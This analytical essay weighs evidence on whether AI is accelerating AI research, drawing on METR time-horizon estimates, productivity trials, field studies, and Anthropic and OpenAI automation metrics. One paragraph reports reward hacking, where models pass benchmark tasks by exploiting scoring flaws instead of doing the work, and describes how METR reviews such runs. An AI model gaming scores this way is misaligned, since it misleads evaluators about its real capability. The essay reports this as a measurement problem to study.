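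The difference between the columns also shows how much the estimates depend on the method of testing. Changing the tasks, the testing software and the selection of models cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, even though the models themselves had not changed. METR had also measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

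The newest figures come from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is no faster than METR's January estimate for the period since 2024, but the tasks are different, which could hide a small change in pace.

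The two measures are also consistent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months. Both measures suggest that the rate of progress rose around 2024 and has stayed roughly constant since, at least for public models.

### When models outgrow the tests

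These estimates are least reliable for the newest models, which matter most for detecting an explosion. The usual problem is saturation, which happens when scores get so close to a test's ceiling that they can't rise much further. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but two later models scored only 88.7% and 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating. A chart of MMLU scores alone would make it look as though AI progress had nearly stopped.

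The ECI avoids this by giving more weight in practice to the harder tests that still separate the best models, but fewer such tests exist for the most capable models. The 90% interval was about three points wide for o3 and is more than six points wide for Claude Fable 5. Some of the extra width arises because uncertainty grows with distance from the two models whose scores are fixed to set the scale.

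Saturation affects the time horizon differently. METR estimates a model's horizon by comparing tasks it can do with longer ones it can't. When a model completes many of the longest tasks, METR has few failures from which to estimate where its success rate falls to 50%, and the result can be almost any large number. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Lee reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

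METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already concluded that METR needed much longer tasks, since most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. METR's November update includes much longer tasks, but the human times for at least some of them are estimates.

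Reward hacking adds to the uncertainty. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR searches for suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several people then review them and decide whether to change the score. If they change a pass to a failure, the model's horizon falls. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions could change a leading model's horizon by hours.

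### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

All this makes it hard to interpret the most striking result of 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April but did not release to the general public. METR estimated its 50% horizon at at least 16 hours, the limit of what the tasks could measure. Some commentators took this as a sign that progress had suddenly sped up.

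The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that the tasks were far from exhausted if the required success rate was 80% instead of 50%. He also attributed much of the recent improvement to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking, not to larger models.

Marcus is right that the 80% horizon is easier to measure here, but the jump still appears in the 80% estimates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and Naam gives Mythos Preview one of four hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, it should have grown only to about 100 minutes in the two months between the models. However, the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 27 to 170 minutes. If its true horizon was 170 minutes, the same growth rate would have brought it to four hours, and there was no jump.

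The 50% and 80% horizons can also give different impressions of the same model. Between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 50% horizon doubled from about six hours to twelve, while the 80% horizon rose only from 66 minutes to 70. The 50% horizon alone would have suggested a dramatic acceleration, and the 80% horizon almost no progress.

Marcus cites a chart by Naam in which Mythos Preview is not far off the ECI trend. Epoch's September data include no score for Mythos Preview, but they do include one for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released two months after Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, half a point above the trend line. If Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in April, public models did not have that lead in June.

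Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, also covers unreleased models. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The growth in the public scores of Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, 1.7. They rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5.

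But Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, and the public scores support his argument. Claude 3 Opus was the best public model when it came out, Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5, and Fable 5 was the best again. Across all companies, the highest score rose about 15 points a year in the earlier period and 18 in the later one, only 1.2 times as fast. Even that ratio is probably too high, because the later period ends on the day of a new record.

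*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise constant rate of progress, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Public benchmarks can't show which reading is correct.

### Benchmarks and real work

*AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a more specific version of the explosion hypothesis. According to Naam, its original curve had AI completing software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take them more than a year by the end of 2027. METR's figure of about a working week is far shorter. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the twofold speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario. AI could speed up research that much without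 completing very long tasks alone, for instance by helping people with many short ones.

Naam thinks that even the benchmark horizon greatly overstates what AI can do at work. From figures published by OpenAI and Google, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer.

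Some of this gap comes from how time is counted. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well can be up to ten times faster. A constant gap also wouldn't affect the doubling time. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. This would be good evidence against an explosion if employees gave the agents the same kind of work throughout, but OpenAI warns that employees may have changed what they delegated as the models improved. If they delegated harder tasks, the success rate would understate the improvement.

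The benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, including automatic scoring, no need to work with others, and few penalties for mistakes. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

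AI can perform worse at some kinds of task and still improve at them just as quickly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, although the time horizons differed greatly. But companies have since done much more reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore also the easiest to train on. Epoch gives this as a reason the acceleration it found may not extend beyond programming and mathematics.

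METR tested judgement more directly in its November update. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is part of AI research, so it could become a bottleneck if models improve at it more slowly than at coding. Testing later models on the same tasks would show whether that is happening.

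## What experiments and field studies show about how much AI speeds up work

Benchmarks measure what models can do alone, but people working with models still do most AI research. In 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment on how AI affects the speed of people's work, and found that it slowed the participants down.

### METR's randomised trials

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks that their projects needed, averaging about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. They defined the tasks before the flip, so they could not choose easier ones when they were allowed AI.

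Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

That figure is now mostly of historical interest. The programmers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer than half had used the main editing tool before. They also knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The gap between what people believed and what METR measured still matters, because many estimates of how much AI speeds up work rely on people's impressions of their own work.

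METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase), so neither result rules out that AI had no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the data, estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

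METR thinks the true effect was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Holding back a few tasks from a trial can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. Across all ten, AI saves 26%. If the developer withholds the last two, the measured saving would be only 10%.

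Timing also became less reliable. Developers worked on other things while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, or assigning each developer to use AI for either all tasks or none. The second option would reduce the problem with tasks, but even more of the enthusiastic users would probably refuse to join. Randomised trials therefore work worst for the heaviest users, who probably most resemble staff at AI companies.

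### More code, fewer finished products

Field studies don't require anyone to give up AI, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review before they become part of the product. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers were writing 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025.

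This raw figure includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they adopted it, using developers whose AI use had not changed as a baseline. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company was an unusually favourable case, with no limit on AI spending and many new projects. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12% and could have been due to chance.

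The gain grew over time, but He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of developers getting more practice, so the growth does not clearly support the feedback hypothesis. When they tested for a jump after each major model release, they found one just as large after a made-up release date in August 2025.

Code review became a bottleneck because the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company responded mostly by using AI reviewers, and the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though slower-developing problems could have gone unnoticed. Companies can evidently ease such a bottleneck if they accept less human checking.

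*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, examines whether extra code becomes finished software. The economists studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended.

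| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The measured increase in coding activity was 17-fold in lines of code, 180% in commits and 30% in releases. The 180% figure is the one commonly quoted. Counting releases may understate the gain if each release now contains more, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

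Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them. Slow discovery matters for the economy but much less for AI research, because a laboratory can use its own software immediately. The number of releases is therefore a better comparison for AI research than downloads or ratings, although the study excludes software that companies write for internal use.

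### How a tenfold gain becomes a twofold one

As in the ten-week project described earlier, the overall gain is limited because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that part is larger, and AI makes 60 hours of a 100-hour research project ten times faster. The project then takes 6 + 40 = 46 hours, so the team completes about 2.2 times as many projects in the same time. Even if AI did its part instantly, the team would complete only 2.5 times as many.

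After the first speed-up, the unchanged work takes up 87% of the team's time. If a better model doubles the speed of the AI-assisted part, to 20 times the original, the project time falls only from 46 hours to 43, and output rises by 7%. A coding model could therefore improve greatly with little effect on the pace of research.

This calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. Researchers might instead use cheap code to run extra analyses, which could partly make up for having less time to think. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses a standard economic formula that allows for this:

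uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here β is the share of time that the AI-assisted tasks took before AI, and g is how many times faster they have become. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If σ is 0, the mix of work is fixed and the formula gives the 2.2 above. As σ approaches 1, uplift approaches g^β.

The gain is smaller still when experiments have to wait for chips. Kwa cites a proposal by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which, if the supply of chips is fixed, overall research speed rises as uplift to the power of 0.55. The table applies both formulas to the same example, with β = 0.6 and g = 10.

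| Elasticity σ | Uplift of researchers | Overall research speed with chips fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 for software, which is near the pessimistic end. Kwa thinks the elasticity is at least 0.5 at Anthropic, because staff there could hardly have increased their code output as much as the company reports if other work limited them that much. But his argument assumes that the new code is as valuable as the old, and he acknowledges that some of the new code may be padded or barely useful.

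The estimated uplift also depends on whether the time shares come from before or after people adopted AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who now spends four hours a day on tasks that AI makes four times faster, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would take 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the uplift appears to be 2.5. But if the tasks took up half the day before AI, a fourfold speed-up cuts eight hours of work to five, and the uplift is only 1.6.

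The higher figure also assumes that all the work was worth doing. METR estimated that seven of its staff were 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they did with an AI coding agent, but it treats these figures as upper limits on their real productivity gains. In a small sample of one staff member's work, tasks that person would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time.

METR (2026) therefore ran a separate survey asking 349 technical workers about both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how badly the programmers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed.

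### Can agents do the remaining work?

Uplift could rise quickly if AI took over some of the work that now slows projects down, such as choosing what to investigate and recognising when an approach has failed. In the 100-hour example, if AI also made half of the remaining 40 hours of work ten times faster, the project would take 28 hours and uplift would rise from 2.2 to 3.6.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model have changed. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to chips for experiments.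 Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, many similar to the authors' own, then abandoned them after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

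AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to rethink the research. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, companies could use their judgements to train better agents. We can't tell from these two projects whether they can, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right both times.

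The evidence covers only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Still, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found nearly all the same problems. Companies have since released stronger models. It is also unclear how much progress at the leading companies depends on this kind of open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving well-defined metrics, which agents already do well, poor judgement limits progress less than these results suggest.

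### From uplift to the pace of progress

Random assignment can show that AI changed how long particular tasks took, but not how fast the leading models are improving as a result, which also depends on the supply of chips and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The field studies don't show how fast the models are improving either, since most of the developers in them were writing ordinary software.

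To test for feedback, researchers would also need to know whether uplift is growing, and how fast. The trials and field studies measured different people doing different work, so their results can't be combined to show a trend. METR's two trials come closest to a repeated experiment. The first found a 19% slowdown, and the second found an 18% time saving among returning developers. Two measurements would be too few to show whether the rate of change is rising, even if their confidence intervals were narrow.

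The median respondent to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. That would be growth of about 54% in the first year and 25% in the second, whereas growth in an explosion would accelerate. But respondents were recalling the first figure and guessing the last, so the survey mainly shows that they did not expect their own gains to accelerate.

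## What the laboratories' own records show

Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of their internal research records. Most of these records show how much work AI does, which is easier to measure than how much faster the models improve as a result.

### How much code AI writes

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into the software it runs. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers 80% a conservative figure because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and automatic generators, not people, produce some of the rest. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

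*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet, Google's parent company, which told investors early in 2026 that AI generated half of all new code at Google. Google and the other company may count AI-generated code differently, so this doesn't show that Google was behind.

The share of code written by AI does not indicate how fast research is moving. Compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's instructions into ones a chip can run, have produced nearly all machine code for decades, through both fast and slow periods. Once AI writes nearly all the code, its share can barely rise, whether progress is steady or explosive.

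The volume of code has no such ceiling. The number of lines that each Anthropic engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. (Elsewhere in the same article, Anthropic compares the eightfold figure with 2021–2025, which can't be quite right as well, since output had already risen in 2025.)

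Together, the two figures suggest that 80% is too low. If engineers merge eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times everything they used to merge. But Kwa notes that people now write very little code by hand, so much of that 20% probably comes from Claude or from automatic generators.

Anthropic also reports that programmers saved about one billion sets of changes to GitHub in 2025, and that by mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Software has not improved 14 times as fast, so the volume of changes can be a poor measure of progress. Demirer and colleagues found only a small rise in finished releases per developer.

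### From eight times the code to twice the research

Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out how much of it was real. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. If M is the factor by which code output rose and β is the share of time that coding took before AI, his simplest version is:

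uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This is the case in which the elasticity σ equals 1. Other values make surprisingly little difference.

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up of each hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers spend less time coding and much more on other work. Code output could then have risen eightfold only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. When σ is high, researchers code for most of the day, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same output. Kwa points out that these effects cancel almost exactly when output has risen about 7.4-fold, so it is partly luck that the result changes little with σ when the rise is eightfold.

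He also tried a version in which AI helps much more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, and got 2.3 to 2.7. The simplest version gives 3.2 if AI also makes the rest of research 1.3 times as fast. His central estimate is about 2.5.

The assumption about the value of new code is the weakest. Programmers in METR's first trial wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the confidence interval is 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing eight by 1.8 gives a 4.4-fold increase, which lowers the uplift to about 2.

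Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thinks the discount could be larger. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of what remains has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, and Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush also questions which people the average covers. Anthropic counts everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so sales staff who start writing small programs change the average. He finds a twofold uplift plausible but objects to shifting one's view so far based on a single metric.

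In response to the point about wordiness, Kwa argues that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code by late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and that later models do not seem much wordier. Most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 times must therefore have another cause. This argument doesn't address low-value code, and some of the code certainly is low-value. For example, in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them. Anthropic separately found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were small fixes that staff would usually put off. That is far less than half, but the share of tasks is a poor guide to the share of lines. The company could settle much of the argument by sampling its merged code and checking how much is still in use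 a few months later.

The trend is more informative than the level, because a constant discount for wordy or useless code cancels out in comparisons between quarters. Kwa gives Anthropic's code output for three quarters, and Clark's October figure of almost ten times provides a rough fourth data point. The uplifts below come from Kwa's simplest formula.

| Period | Code per contributor (2021–2024 = 1) | Uplift | Rise since previous reading |
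|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 52% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 17% |
| October 2026 | almost 10 | almost 3.2 | almost 12% |

The percentages in the last column shrink, whereas they should grow if coding were part of an explosive loop. Kwa calculated in July that a simple exponential fit put output above ten times by the end of June, but in October Clark gave a figure just under ten, though Clark may have been using an older number or counting differently. So the code figures look more like a large step than an explosion. The step came in the quarter when staff were using Claude Mythos Preview. Human code review, which Anthropic describes as a new bottleneck, may explain part of the slowdown since.

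### What the staff and the company estimate

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded most optional extras. Kwa's formula gives 2.4 for the same quarter. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat below four, partly because METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

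A single survey can't show a trend, and small surveys are easy to misreport. METR examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It expected the company to correct its account of an earlier staff survey, because one respondent had never directly said that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to be able to stand in for a junior employee within three months.

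Anthropic estimates a smaller speedup for the company overall than its staff estimate for their own output. In April it put the overall acceleration well below a factor of two. Its August risk report still put the figure below two, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), though the report called research significantly faster. METR later estimated a factor of about two in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal evidence that is mostly not public.

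Kwa thinks these numbers are compatible, because research also needs chips. Under Greenblatt's proposed formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 would double its speed. Kwa is not reassured, because compute is tripling every year, which by the same formula multiplies effective research input by about 1.6 a year even without help from AI.

### How much research AI leads

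In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

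Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic got these figures by having its own models rate the work described in Slack messages and other internal documents.

Steady improvement can produce a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, even though the rise looks like an explosion. Suppose most research tasks are of medium difficulty, a few are very easy or very hard, and AI leads every task below a certain difficulty. If AI's ability rises in equal steps and task difficulty follows the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, the share of tasks it leads goes from 0.7% to 1.8%, 4.7%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. The first four steps cover roughly the same range as Anthropic's two readings.

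The odds are the share of work that Claude leads divided by the share it doesn't. Steady improvement multiplies the odds by the same factor in each period, whereas feedback makes the factor grow. Going from 1% to 26% multiplies the odds by about 35. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the share should reach about two thirds three months after the August reading and 92% after six. A much higher share at three months would suggest acceleration. A reading at six months would hardly distinguish the two hypotheses, because the share would be close to 100% under either. These projections assume a starting share of 1%, but if "less than 1%" meant 0.5%, the factor was 70.

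The ratings could also drift, because a newer Claude may judge the same work differently and staff may write about their work differently once agents do more of it. Anthropic could check this by keeping one rating model fixed and having people grade a sample without seeing its ratings. The share of tasks is also uncertain because there is no settled list of tasks to count. As Epoch AI explains, O*NET, the standard American database of jobs, describes AI research too broadly to provide one.

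Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, but a Claude model judged the results, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Anthropic also gives each model the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions against treating these results as real training speed-ups, because the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

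In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI made its best-known claim, that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Yet Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. Agents therefore completed less than half of their successful tasks alone, and the share of all attempts they completed alone must be even lower. For example, if agents succeed at 60% of such tasks and need help with half of those, they complete only 30% alone. OpenAI could test for feedback by tracking the share of all attempts that succeed without help on the same kinds of task, using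 the odds as with Anthropic's index.

OpenAI's safety framework also has a "High" level for self-improvement. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. That would be a large gain, roughly equivalent to doubling the staff, but without more chips the pace of research would less than double. A High rating would therefore be good evidence of a step up from 2024, but it could not show whether the next step would come sooner, because the level is measured against a fixed baseline and a company crosses it only once. Google DeepMind has a comparable threshold for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

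### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls Anthropic's index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The index does indicate that staff trust Claude with more work, but whether they get more research done depends on which work they give it.

Claude can lead the same share of tasks on two teams but speed up their research by different amounts. One team might complete 100 research tasks a month, then give Claude 35 minor jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude would lead 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but the original 100 would take just as long as before. A second team might hand over 26 of its 100 tasks, all equally long, and use the time saved to do more work, with Claude still leading 26% of the tasks. That team would complete about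 35% more work if supervising Claude took no time, and about 15% more if supervision took half as long as doing the job.

Progress can also speed up enormously while the score barely changes. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that research could be almost entirely automated and still wait on a single human task, such as setting the direction. Automating that last task could have this effect. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, the team could be at most ten times as fast. At 99%, the limit would be 100 times. The last few percentage points therefore matter far more than the first 50, but they come when the score is already near its maximum.

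Anthropic argues that the remaining human work may matter less than sceptics think. Breakthrough ideas are years apart, it says, and between them researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, the company expects "compounding acceleration", because each person can steer more and more work.

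This is persuasive evidence of a faster rate, but less persuasive evidence of compounding. If each researcher goes from running one project to five, output rises and then stays at the new level, unless the next model lets them run 25. Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, which suggests that deciding what to do is already a constraint.

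Claude's progress at making those decisions therefore deserves more attention than its share of the code. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had sent a session in a poor direction, then had various models suggest what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 above the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. On another 127 occasions, when the researcher had already made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

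Anthropic let agents run a research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents' hours would raise any index of AI-led research, even though their work may have done little to improve the next model.

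### Records that would show more

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for the automation of AI research. Several concern safety and human oversight. The table covers the metrics that bear most directly on the pace of progress, and adds what the two hypotheses would predict for each.

| Metric | If the rate has settled at a higher level | If progress is feeding on itself | Other possible causes of a change |
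|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | They shift to directing AI, then their hours per finished project level off | Hours per finished project keep falling, faster each year | New company priorities |
| Staff estimates of uplift | Answers rise, then level off | Each new model brings a larger rise than the last | Novelty, changing expectations |
| Number of researchers | Output per researcher rises, then levels off | Output per researcher rises faster and faster | Funding, hiring conditions |
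| How a company divides its compute | The share for internal AI agents rises, then levels off | The share keeps rising while efficiency improves faster and faster | Customer demand, cheaper models |
| Capital's share of research spending | The share rises, then levels off | The share approaches 100% while efficiency improves faster and faster | Larger training runs, chip prices, waste |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | It falls by the same percentage each year | Each halving takes less time than the last | Larger training runs, better data |

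The middle columns assume that ideas do not get harder to find. If they do, a rise in uplift alone would not show an explosion.

Software could record how researchers spend their time by using AI to classify what is on their screens. If people spent less time writing code and more time reviewing Claude's, that would be good evidence of automation. But these records would miss time spent thinking about a problem on the way home, and they wouldn't show whether an hour of review is more tiring than an hour of coding. Laboratories would also need to count finished projects, since a team can spend all day directing agents and complete no more research than before.

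Capital's share is compute spending divided by all research and development spending. Companies already have the figures, but a rise in the share is ambiguous. A company that spends $1 billion on staff and $3 billion on compute has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its compute budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 86%, even if AI has taken over no work.

Breaking compute down by use helps to separate these cases, because it distinguishes chips that run research agents from chips that train models. Early growth in these figures can still mislead. The share of OpenAI's compute used for internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, but it must have started at 1% or less, since no share can exceed 100%, and it cannot rise 100-fold again.

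The last metric in the table is the closest to S, the software efficiency in the growth law, so it measures progress directly. To estimate it well, companies would have to train some extra models and keep the size of the training runs constant. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company that moved from the smaller runs to the larger ones would appear to have made its software about four times as efficient without any new ideas.

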